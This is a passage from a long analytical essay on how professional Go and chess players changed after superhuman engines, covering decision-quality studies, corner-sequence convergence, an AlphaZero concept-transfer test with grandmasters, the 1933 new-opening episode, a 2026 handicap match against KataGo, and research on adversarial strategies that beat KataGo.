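Chess players met superhuman engines earlier and more gradually than Go players did. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) measured the effect in *Computers and chess masters* by grading more than 11.6 million moves with the engine Stockfish 16. The games came from each year's 20 best players, the 20 best under 20 and the 20 best over 65, between 1985 and 2021.

Decision quality mostly rose steadily over the period. Only the young players improved suddenly, in the late 1990s, when home computers and the internet gave them access to strong engines and large collections of games. Engines like AlphaZero had made no significant difference to the best players by 2021, and both the top players and the juniors played slightly worse in the last two years of the data.

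Commercial chess engines caught up with the best players between 2002 and 2006, after decades of gradual improvement, so chess had no sudden change like the one in Go in 2017. Bilalić and colleagues also left out the first ten moves of every game, which elite players know by heart, and Go players improved most in the opening. The chess result is therefore compatible with the Go result, and also with Carlsen's praise of AlphaZero, since a player can change style without becoming more accurate.

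### The engine marks its own pupils

All these scores come from engines, and the players had trained with engines. A rising DQI might therefore show only that professionals had come to agree with the engines. If KataGo overrated some opening and everyone copied it, their scores would rise while their play got worse.

Choi and colleagues found that professionals chose the engine's first suggestion more often after 2017, with the largest increase among younger players. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reviews earlier work in which researchers replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The program and the human players chose the same move more and more often over time, with a steep increase from 2017.

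The earlier part of that trend counts against the objection. Players in the 19th century had no engine to copy, yet their play was already moving towards what an engine would later choose. That would be hard to explain if the engine's choices were arbitrary. The long trend also suggests that Go players were improving before 2016, perhaps from one generation to the next, which the flat DQI line would not show.

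The program players trained with was not always the one used to evaluate their moves, either. The DQI is calculated with KataGo, which did not exist until 2019, while the scores started rising soon after 2017. Players who had trained with Leela or Leela Zero therefore also improved by KataGo's standards. But these engines learned by similar methods, so they may share some mistakes. Choi and colleagues' study is more vulnerable to this problem, because it evaluated moves with Leela Zero, which Korean professionals also trained with.

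The engines learned their estimates from the results of finished games, and they beat every human player. They are therefore very good at predicting what would happen if two engines continued the game. Only games between people can show whether their advice helps one person beat another.

Choi and colleagues also studied those games and found that younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones before 2017 and 58.5% afterwards. After adjusting for rank and other factors, they estimated the younger players' gain at 2.4 percentage points, of which better opening moves explained about a fifth. Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway, because between 2015 and 2019 many of the younger players were approaching their best years and many of the older ones had passed theirs.

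Engine scores are also more weakly linked to winning than the engine's estimates imply. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so a player who does one point better on each should gain about 15 points of win rate by the engine's estimate. In the actual games, players whose average was one point better were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to win, about a sixth of the estimated gain.

Go games are long, and players make bigger mistakes later on. Across whole games, the Korean professionals gave away 3.52 points per move on average, so they often lost leads that an engine would have protected. Noise in the engine's scores would also make the link look weaker than it is.

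The player whose moves most often match the engine's also has a very good record. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* cites a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, which found that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, chose KataGo's suggested move 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5% for professionals. He is only one player, and his talent may explain both his choice of moves and his wins, but it would be odd for him to win so much if KataGo's suggestions were bad.

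Games between people cannot show whether the whole profession improved. Every game has a winner and a loser, so if all professionals became much stronger at once, the average professional would still win half the time. Ratings have the same limitation, because Go's Elo system converts the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning and so measures strength only relative to other players. To measure a shared improvement, researchers would need an opponent of fixed strength, and an engine could serve as one.

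### Two stones against KataGo

An even game against a modern engine would reveal little about how well a person plays, because the person would almost always lose. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human rating below 3,900 and AlphaGo Zero's at 5,185. Taken at face value, the Elo formula gives a person rated 3,900 about one win in 1,600 games. A two-stone handicap, like the one in Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026, makes the contest close enough to be informative.

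The other conditions also favoured him. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds for every move and could not calculate while he was thinking. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he was estimated to be 18.5 points ahead at the start of the final game, with a 99% chance of winning.

After losing the first game heavily, he chose a long corner sequence in the second that used up space early, so that KataGo had less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points, though he said afterwards that he had thought at one stage that he was losing. In the third he avoided fights, built up territory and won by 11.5 points.

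If the head start was worth 18.5 points, KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third. These figures are only a rough guide to skill, because a player who is ahead often gives up points to make the win safer.

Although the engine gave him a 99% chance of winning, people in the Go world had thought that winning even one game would be a success for him, and he lost one of the three. The estimate assumes that both sides play at the engine's level, but a person given a 99% chance still has to play the remaining hundred or so moves against an opponent who makes far fewer mistakes. Choi and colleagues' figures showed the same gap between the engine's estimates and human results.

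The match shows that the best human player in 2026, with two extra stones and a careful plan, could beat a very strong engine. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits the handicap, which changes what the result means. Shin Jin-seo himself said it was impossible at this point to beat AI on even terms, according to Live in the Future.

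The match is weak evidence that professionals have improved since 2016, because it had only three games. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would still win at least two of the three about 22% of the time. The professional had also prepared for this opponent. He said he had lost easily when he copied the engine's moves, because they led to heavy fighting, so his wins may have come as much from avoiding complications as from greater skill.

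The bigger difficulty is that there is no result from before 2016 to compare it with. The South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which 观察者网 cites, notes that KataGo had won overwhelmingly in earlier two-stone games against professionals, which makes his two wins more impressive. But those professionals also played in the engine era. No professional of 2015 played this version of KataGo with two stones, so nobody knows whether Lee Sedol at his best would have lost all three games or won two. Testing today's professionals wouldn't settle this, because they have all had years of exposure to engines.

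## Did players learn the engines' ideas or copy their moves?

A professional who invades early at the 3-3 point may know why the move works or may only remember that KataGo recommends it, and the move is the same either way. Shin and colleagues tried to separate memory from judgement using records of past games, but those records don't include what a player had already seen at home. A transfer test is an experiment that can separate the two better. People study a machine's solutions to some problems, then tackle new problems of the same kind without help. Memorised answers are little use on the new problems, so an improvement suggests that people have learned something more general.

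Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network, kept those that seemed both useful and new, and tested whether four of the world's best chess grandmasters could learn them (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

### Extracting an idea that has no name

Schut's team wanted to find ideas that people might not have, so they began with AlphaZero's choices rather than a list of human concepts like the one McGrath and colleagues had used for their probes.

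They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. As before, z is the list of 16,384 numbers that one layer produces for a position. A concept is another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a single number, v · z, which is higher when the position contains more of the concept.

To find v, the team let AlphaZero search from a position and compared the line of play it preferred with an inferior line it had also examined. If AlphaZero rated one line clearly higher, the positions along that line should contain more of whatever made it better. The team therefore solved this problem:

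minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is its activity after t moves of the inferior one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. Minimising it sets most entries to zero, which keeps the concept narrow. (The inequality needs a margin as well, since a list of nothing but zeros would otherwise satisfy it.)

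For plans that are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the team reversed the inequality. They also added inferior lines that branched off a move or two later, so that fewer directions would fit by accident. They ignored pairs of lines with nearly the same evaluation, because AlphaZero's preference might have been arbitrary.

The positions came from AlphaZero's own games. The team picked those where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one, so both were very strong, and an idea found in only one of them was likely to be advanced.

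### Two filters

A direction found in this way might fit only the position it came from, or it might represent an idea every club player knows. The team used two filters to remove such cases.

The first was teachability. The researchers collected other positions in which the same direction separated AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the finished program's first choice in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained it on some of the positions until its move probabilities resembled the finished program's, then tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The first student improved much more, even when the test used random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, it reached a level that would have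 taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was novelty. The team ran positions from AlphaZero's games and positions from grandmasters' games through the network, and worked out the main directions in which the activity varied for each set. Then they tried to rebuild the concept v from each set of directions:

novelty = (error when rebuilding v from human games) − (error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games)

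The error is the squared distance between v and the closest list the directions can produce. A positive score means AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do. The researchers repeated the calculation with different numbers of directions and kept a concept only if the score was positive every time. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about one candidate in 57 passed both filters.

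There was fairly little room for new ideas. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, AlphaZero's games produced activity in 8,269 independent directions and human games in 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The board positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those in human games, which makes it likelier that the extra directions reflect how it plays. But the filter measures novelty through AlphaZero's network and against a sample of human games, so an old idea that grandmasters rarely have a chance to use could also pass.

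One surviving concept involved a bishop move early in the game. The grandmaster who saw the position put the bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. Four moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six. This leaves White better because the pawn on h6 exposes Black's king, and without the pawn on that square White would be lost.

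In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared to push a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving piece placement. They concede that it is not obvious why these two plans belong to a single concept.

This difficulty may be common in strong networks. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different program, which plays at grandmaster level. The program's early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

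### Four grandmasters

All four players held or had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round, and no two players had the same concepts.

In the first round the players solved puzzles unaided. In the second they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, but no explanation in words. In the third they solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. The researchers randomly split the puzzles between the first and third rounds, and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

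| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | New puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every player improved, and the one who began with no correct answers gained the most. The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3, and worse on 2. If the lesson had done nothing, and each of the 10 changes had been equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, at least 8 would have been improvements about 5% of the time.

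Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores fell on two of the 13 concepts and did not change on three, and a spread that wide implies a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain would then be at most 2.7 times its standard error instead of seven times, so the evidence is real but a good deal weaker than reported.

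The experiment also had no human control group. The researchers acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may only have primed the players to look for strange moves, but reply that players at this level routinely search for non-obvious ideas. Yet the players had missed three-quarters of the puzzles in the first round, and a dozen examples in which an odd-looking move was right would encourage them to take the next such move more seriously.

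The team could rule this out when the students were networks by giving one of them random positions from AlphaZero's games. The same comparison with people would have needed more grandmasters or more of their time. The team also did not test the players again weeks later, so the gain may have been short-lived.

The players' comments give some reason to think they learned more than just to expect odd moves. One explained that the quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn, and left the queen better placed if White later pushed the pawn in front of the king, a push the player called "not natural". A player who can explain a plan like this has at least understood it, although we can't tell from the test how far the understanding extends.

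### New corner sequences, and fewer of them

Most of the evidence on copying in Go comes from game records, and joseki, the standard corner sequences, are the natural place to look. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) searched nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 for joseki, counting the first eight alternating moves in a corner as one sequence.

The sequences that had dominated before 2017 quickly fell out of use. Four of the five most popular sequences of the engine era had been rare before it, and the most popular rose from almost none to 18.7% of sequences played. By the engines' win-rate estimates, the new sequences were also fairer to both players than the old ones.

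At the same time, players settled on fewer sequences. For about 15 years the four most common made up between 8% and 13% of the total, but after engines became available their share rose to 37%. Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. It is the sum of the squared shares, Σ sᵢ², and its inverse is the number of equally popular sequences that would give the same concentration. The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to professionals going from about 200 equally popular sequences to about 20.

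Convergence could come from either copying or understanding. If one sequence really is best, players who have worked out why will choose it as reliably as players who have memorised it. The differences between players are a little more informative. Among the top tenth of professionals, the ten leading sequences of 2021 made up 66.8% of those played, against 52.6% among the bottom tenth. The researchers suggest that only very strong players can work out how to continue from the engines' choices, because engines don't explain them. If players were only copying by rote, weaker professionals should have found it just as easy.

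A simpler possible explanation is that the best players spend more time with engines and have more prize money at stake, neither of which the study measured. Players also spent less time on the corner sequences and more on the later stages, when the game had moved beyond anything they could have prepared. Someone reciting the sequence from memory would use their time this way, but so would someone who had thought it through at home.

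Copying was common in Go long before engines. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Bret Beheim of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology describes an opening move that grew popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the century, judged it inferior to the alternatives, and it disappeared from professional play shortly afterwards. Players dropped the move on his authority, despite its record, so professionals who follow an engine's evaluations are not behaving in an entirely new way.

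Beheim's data on 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024 make the engines' influence look smaller. He found a rapid increase in new openings in the early 20th century, a die-off during the Cold War, and only a modest, short-lived disruption after AlphaGo.

This doesn't contradict the joseki study, because much of Beheim's analysis concerns the first two moves of a game. Those moves usually go to one of a few points near the corners, and they can stay the same while the fighting around them changes completely.

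His figures also suggest another cause of convergence. Opening variety rose with the number of players up to a point and then fell, and its recent decline came as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. Professionals usually review a game together afterwards, so a more connected profession would share more habits even without engines. But a gradual merging can't easily explain the corner sequences, whose concentration barely moved for 15 years and then tripled.

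### Leaving more of the board unsettled

Corner sequences are short enough to memorise, but a habit that runs through the whole middle game is harder to learn by rote. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured one such habit, which they call strategic tension. Tension is high when several areas of the board are unsettled and depend on each other, so one move can change the prospects of all of them.

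They used KataGo to predict who would end up owning each point of the board, and divided the position into groups of stones and contested zones. They then added a stone at a randomly chosen empty point, recorded how the prediction changed for each group and zone, and repeated this many times. The strength of the link between two areas i and j is:

w(i, j) = F(d) × |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| × √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19

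Δᵢ is the change in predicted ownership of area i after the extra stone, so the middle term is large when the two areas tend to change together, in the same or opposite directions. F(d) shrinks as the distance between the areas grows. The E terms depend on how close a group is to capture, how much open space it touches or how big a zone is. The board is 19 lines wide, which is where the 19 comes from.

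The links form a table of numbers, and the measure of tension, λ₁, is the table's largest eigenvalue. If a disturbance spreads repeatedly along the links, λ₁ is the factor by which it eventually grows at each step. Adding up the average tension over the first 200 moves gives one figure for each period's games.

Professionals since 2016 have kept more of the board unsettled than their predecessors, and their games come close to those of the engine Leela Zero. But this tension began rising before AlphaGo. It was fairly flat from 1980 to 2007, increased faster after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed high.

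Cerioli and colleagues connect the earlier rise with the first engines that judged positions by random playouts, such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. These engines are unlikely to be the main cause, because they were much weaker than professionals, and even the 2015 release of Crazy Stone did not improve professional play. Online play, shorter time limits, or a new generation of players could each have encouraged more complicated games, but the study did not test any of these. Whatever the cause, some of the change that people credit to AlphaGo was already under way.

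The way professional play changed is evidence against simple imitation. Compared with players before 2016, today's professionals place stones slightly closer to the previous move, farther from the edge of the board, and more often in contact with enemy stones. Engines playing each other in tournaments do the opposite in all three respects. So although professionals' games have become more like the engines' in overall structure, the players have not copied the engines' most noticeable habits.

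High tension isn't a sign of skill by itself, however. Randomly chosen moves produce more of it than professional play, and beginners' games have more than masters' games because beginners leave weak groups everywhere. Professionals might reach unsettled positions only because the openings they memorised lead there. Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced positions, people's error rates rose through the late middle of the game, while engines stayed accurate throughout. Professionals now enter positions that engines handle well but that they themselves still find difficult.

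### What the players say

People in the game disagree about how well anyone understands the engines' moves. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) describes players who train to reproduce an engine's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasons for them.

The usual example is Shin Jin-seo, whose moves match the engines' 37.5% of the time, compared with a professional average of 28.5%. According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), he spends more than ten hours a day with engines.

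These numbers support a milder conclusion than people often draw. Even the most engine-like player in the world departs from the engine's suggestion in more than three moves out of five. Some of his matches are moves any strong player would find, because the position leaves no sensible alternative. Some of his departures are moves the engine rates about as highly as its own choice. He matches the engine on 9 more moves per 100 than the average, which is little evidence of whether he understands those 9.

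Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University in South Korea, told MIT Technology Review that the best players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the engines' moves. The magazine's article, *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, also quotes a leading player, Kim, who says that learning from an engine is more about "developing a gut feeling" than reasoning through each move. Another person in the article, who learned Go as an art, objects that copying from an answer key is no longer art.

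Nam and Kim may both be right. A reader commenting on an essay by Karlsson points out that engines let a player see the continuation behind a move and the refutation of each alternative, and that a player can learn a great deal from this even if they are mostly training their pattern recognition on many examples. Strong players relied on trained intuition before engines existed too. An intuition can be reliable even if the player can't put the principle into words, just as people can speak a language fluently without being able to state its rules.

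TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player who regularly practises with engines, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the data of Shin and colleagues show engines had a minimal effect on human performance. This claim is too strong for the opening but more plausible for the rest of the game, where professionals improved little.

Lee Sedol, by contrast, said in a July 2026 lecture, ten years after his match with AlphaGo, that engines had widened the gap between players instead of narrowing it, because the top players make better use of them (서울신문, *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌*, 2026). In September, according to the South Korean newspaper 파이낸셜뉴스, he compared the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo to that between heaven and earth, and said Go had shown how quickly human ability rises as people understand and learn from AI. The game designer Lantz, in *go lives*, considers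 Shin more dominant in Go than Magnus Carlsen is in chess.

Other reports describe a narrowing gap between players. Engines provide strong teaching to players who could not otherwise get it, and Fanatical Futurist reports that more women are climbing the ranks as a result. In the earlier study by Choi and colleagues, weaker professionals reduced their opening errors slightly more than the best did.

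These claims are partly about different gaps. Engines are cheap and always available, so they could help players who lacked good training catch up with the average professional, while a few top players pull away from everyone else. The claims also cover different periods, since the study's figures stop in 2019 and Lee was speaking in 2026.

Elo ratings could settle much of this, because a widening gap should appear as a growing spread in the ratings. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of engines from that of one exceptional player. Lee's explanation also assumes that top players gain more because they understand more. Choi and colleagues drew the same inference from the joseki, and Lee's has the same weakness, since Shin's ten hours a day would give him an advantage even if he only memorised.

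### What it would mean to understand a strategy

Part of the disagreement comes from using "understand" in different senses. Nam, who says that players have not found the general principles, is asking for an explanation. By that standard, professional players have not got far, and neither have the researchers who extracted concepts from AlphaZero and then struggled to describe them.

A player can explain a strategy and still be wrong about it. Before 2016, Go teachers could explain clearly why an early 3-3 invasion was bad, and their advice was wrong. Explanations are still valuable, because once someone has stated a principle, other people can test it and look for exceptions.

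In a second, practical sense, someone understands a strategy if they can use it in positions they have never seen. The four grandmasters passed a transfer test, which measures this, though by a modest margin and without a control group. Shin and colleagues found that players' replies also improved in positions where an opponent had left the engine's main line, which also suggests understanding. By this standard, the professionals have probably learned something rather than merely copied moves.

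In the most demanding sense, learning a strategy means knowing when it fails. The grandmasters' test did not examine this, because the concept applied in every puzzle. A player who had learned only to prefer quiet, odd-looking moves would have done well on it. A better test would include similar-looking positions where the ordinary move is best.

AlphaZero's queen sacrifice works with a black pawn on h6 and loses without one, so the two positions can be used as a test. A player who gives up the queen only when the pawn is on h6 has understood what the sacrifice depends on, even if they can't state the general principle.

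Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo was an informal test of the same kind. He said after the first game that the engine's third move had undone everything he had prepared and that he had wanted to ask for a restart. According to 羊城晚报, he avoided fighting and made no mistakes in the opening, but his lead slowly shrank. At move 90, a slightly inaccurate push forced him to attack a large white group that he could not kill.

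His preparation had helped him only until his opponent first surprised him. He won the next two games with simpler plans of his own, so he had at least some idea of when the engine's way of playing would not work for him.

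## What let players see that the new strategies were good?

Before professionals could learn a new strategy, or even copy it, they had to decide that it was worth playing. Six conditions could have helped them decide:

- an agreed win condition
- an engine with a record of beating the best humans
- the chance to try any alternative and see it refuted
- enough shared concepts to follow the engine's line of play
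- rivals who gain by adopting a good move first
- several engines, trained separately, that agree

The conditions did not all arrive at once, so Go's history offers a rough test of each.

| | New opening, 1933–38 | 1950 to early 2016 | AlphaGo's games only, 2016–17 | Engines at home, from 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed win condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engine that beats the best humans | No | No | Yes | Yes |
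| Any alternative can be tried and refuted | Only by human analysis | Only by human analysis | Only by human analysis | Yes |
| Concepts for following the moves | Yes | Yes | In part | In part |
| Rivals who gain by adopting first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separately trained engines that agree | No | No | No | Increasingly |
| Quality of opening moves | Not measured | Nearly flat | Little change | Sharp rise |

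### What a final score cannot show

Go has always had a win condition, and professionals competed for prizes and rankings for most of the 20th century. Yet the DQI hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, so neither the win condition nor the competition can explain why play improved in 2017 rather than decades earlier.

A final score is weak evidence about any single move, because it reflects the whole game, and a game of Go contains a couple of hundred moves. Suppose a new opening move raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. The standard error of a win rate over n games is about 0.5/√n, so the gain is twice the standard error only after about 2,500 games. Among human players the gain would probably be smaller. If it shrank to about a sixth, as opening advantages did in the games that Choi and colleagues studied, it would be about 0.35 percentage points, and players would need some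 83,000 games to notice it. Even the 19 years of professional games in the joseki study came to fewer than that, and any one sequence appeared in only some of them.

AlphaGo Zero learned from the same win condition, but it played enough games against itself to detect differences that no human could detect in a career.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* notes in a footnote that the quality of professionals' first ten moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then declined. The researchers conjecture that players discovered stronger openings, could not fully appreciate their value, and went back to weaker ones.

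They offer this only as a possibility, and the bump may be noise. Nobody has named the openings. The data are public, so someone could look for sequences that became popular in the early 1980s, scored well with KataGo and then vanished. The opening move that Go Seigen condemned in 1996 is a poor candidate because it was still popular in the early 1990s, after the apparent decline.

### The new opening of 1933

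Go Seigen's own moves had looked wrong when he was young. In the autumn of 1933, when he was 19, he and the 24-year-old Kitani Minoru introduced a style called *shinfuseki*, Japanese for "new opening". Rapley's *Shinfuseki* (2025) reconstructs the episode from game records and writing from the time. The episode is the best available case of professionals judging a radical change without engines.

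Players then usually began a corner at the 3-4 point, or sometimes at 5-4 or 5-3. All three are off the corner's diagonal, so the stone is closer to one side than the other. Kitani and Go Seigen preferred the symmetrical 4-4 and 3-3 points, and sometimes played at the exact centre of the board. Kitani liked to take two neighbouring corners at 4-4 and then place a third stone midway between them.

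The moves had precedents. Players had occasionally started in the centre since the 1670s, and White often used the 4-4 point to settle a corner quickly. In 1930 Kubomatsu Katsukiyō, one of Kitani's teachers, published a series of articles on the central opening. He concluded that professionals avoided it mainly because it led to endless variations that nobody had worked out, rather than because of any clear flaw. He didn't use it regularly until 1934, after the younger men had made these experiments fashionable.

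In the autumn ranking tournament Go Seigen won every game he played and Kitani won six out of seven. These results are weak evidence that the new opening was better, because both men were already winning most of their games. A player with a 60% chance of winning each game with the old opening would still win at least six of seven about 16% of the time. When a magazine surveyed the leading players in March 1934, almost all said it was too early to judge the new style, and many attributed the two men's results to their ability.

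The most famous test was no clearer. Between October 1933 and January 1934, Go Seigen played Hon'inbō Shūsai, the head of the last of the great Go houses and the acknowledged master of the age. Go Seigen opened at 3-3, at 4-4 and in the centre, and lost by two points. He had the advantage of moving first, with no komi to compensate White, but Shūsai could stop play for the day whenever he liked and study the position. Shūsai adjourned before move 160 and returned a week later with an unexpected jump into the centre that took away much of Go Seigen's territory there.

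In 1948 Go Seigen's mentor, Segoe Kensaku, said that the move came from one of Shūsai's pupils, and he lost his management post at the Japanese Go association over the claim. Another of Shūsai's pupils later agreed that the group had found the move while studying the position, but said that Shūsai had not been in the room and might have seen it for himself. Whoever found it, a group of strong players with a week to study one position could work out how to answer it, but they could not do the same for every variation of a new opening.

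The movement's bestselling book, published in January 1934 and apparently written mostly by the Go journalist Yasunaga Hajime, argued that the old corner moves broke the principles of correct play because they favoured one direction. It also appealed to the Doctrine of the Mean, a Chinese classic about balance. Shūsai replied that the old style worked by "shrinking the board and making it easy to read", while the new one was too wide and had no fixed patterns. Two of his pupils wrote a book against the new style. Rapley points out that the rival books analysed the board in much the same way and drew on the same history of openings, but reached opposite conclusions. Shared concepts let the players debate the new style but did not settle whether it was good.

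Players sorted out the new ideas slowly and incompletely. The 5-5 point, one of the wilder experiments, soon went out of fashion, and opening in the centre became a curiosity again. The 4-4 point and, to a lesser extent, the 3-3 point became ordinary choices. Players never stopped using the 3-4 point, which the reformers had rejected on principle. In 1938 Kitani placed his first two stones there against Shūsai, in the old master's last professional game.

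The reformers were therefore right that their main moves were playable, but wrong that the old ones were unsound. Professionals took years to separate the two claims. Many did so by trying moves out in games, though they couldn't be sure why a game had gone well.

Rivalry seems to have affected who tried the moves first. Go Seigen and Kitani had just reached the middle of the professional ranks, where they would play White more often, and without komi White needed a way to catch up. Shūsai did not play in the regular tournaments and had little to gain from a new strategy. Other young players copied the style within weeks. One of them, Kosugi Tei, used an unorthodox opening against Go Seigen in the second round. But a new move also wins games because it surprises opponents, so an early adopter's results can make it look better than it is.

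The win condition may also have helped by letting young players defy their elders. In the tea ceremony, which hereditary heads also governed, few practitioners dared to depart from what the head approved. Rapley wonders whether Go was more open to innovation from below because a game has a winner and a loser, but he leaves the question to others because Go's institutions were changing too. If he is right, the win condition protected people who tried new moves long before players could use it to learn which moves were best.

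### A record, and something to question

Unlike the players of 1933, professionals in March 2016 faced an opponent whose results they could not put down to youth or luck. If a winning record were enough to show players that new strategies were good, opening play should have improved straight away.

Shin and colleagues studied 1.3 million moves by professionals and concluded that players began to decide as engines do once they could see Leela Zero's alternative moves and likely continuations. Watching AlphaGo's moves had not been enough, and South Korean players who had no strong engine while serving as soldiers did not clearly improve either.

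Karlsson links this interpretation to the theory of cognitive apprenticeship. According to the theory, people learn by watching and imitating, which works badly for mental skills, so making the reasoning visible should help. Karlsson is not sure that this explains the improvement. A simpler possibility is that players could ask Leela Zero about any position they liked, whereas AlphaGo's games showed good moves only in the positions that happened to arise. Players gained access to the AI's reasoning and the ability to ask about any position at the same time, so the study cannot show which mattered more.

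Being able to question the engine's moves probably mattered. A player who doubts a move can enter the reply that seems to refute it and see what the engine plays next. If the reply fails, the player can try another. A dispute may start with a vague question, such as whether a wall of stones in Go is worth a small corner, and end a dozen moves later with a group that has plainly died. The player can judge that outcome without trusting the engine.

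Playing out an engine's line shows a player why a move is good only if the line ends in something the player can recognise. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen write that an engine's advice helps most when a person could have thought of the idea but missed a key move later in the sequence. More often the engine's choice rests on a judgement of the whole board, and each of its moves is only slightly better than the human one. The player then loses without making any identifiable mistake. This may partly explain why professionals improved far more in the opening than later in the game, although they had the same engines and the same win condition throughout.

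How much players could learn therefore depended on shared concepts. These concepts mattered less for accepting that a move was good, since players adopted some moves whose general principles, according to Nam Chi-hyung, nobody had yet worked out.

The engine's strength still mattered, as the lack of improvement after Crazy Stone's release suggests, but how strong an engine has to be depends on the learner. *Training with AI* (2023) used the gradual spread of early chess computers to show that these machines helped people improve by standing in for scarce human training partners. A practice partner can be useful without being superhuman, but a source that overturns learners' beliefs about good play has to be better than they are at the point in dispute.

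### When a winning record misleads

An engine's record shows how often it wins, but doesn't guarantee that any particular judgement is right. Researchers have shown that an engine with a strong record can still make very bad judgements.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and during search it could look up how KataGo would reply. When KataGo played without search, the first version of the new program got it to pass too early, which ended the game while the new program was ahead on points. The team blocked that tactic and trained again.

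The second attacker induces KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions a move, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. When KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

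KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring. A human player would have noticed the danger much earlier.

The attacker is bad at Go and loses to ordinary amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A winning record against the strongest player is therefore not sufficient proof of good play.

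Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then carried out the strategy by hand. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a lead that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other Go players soon made the strategy work too. They could accept it without an argument from principle because they could follow the plan, try it themselves and see the ring captured. They accepted it only as a strategy against engines with this weakness, since it is not good against other opponents.

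From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to repair the flaw by beginning 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each. The table shows the attackers' results when the defending engine searched 65,536 positions per move.

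| Repair | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of training attackers and defenders | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

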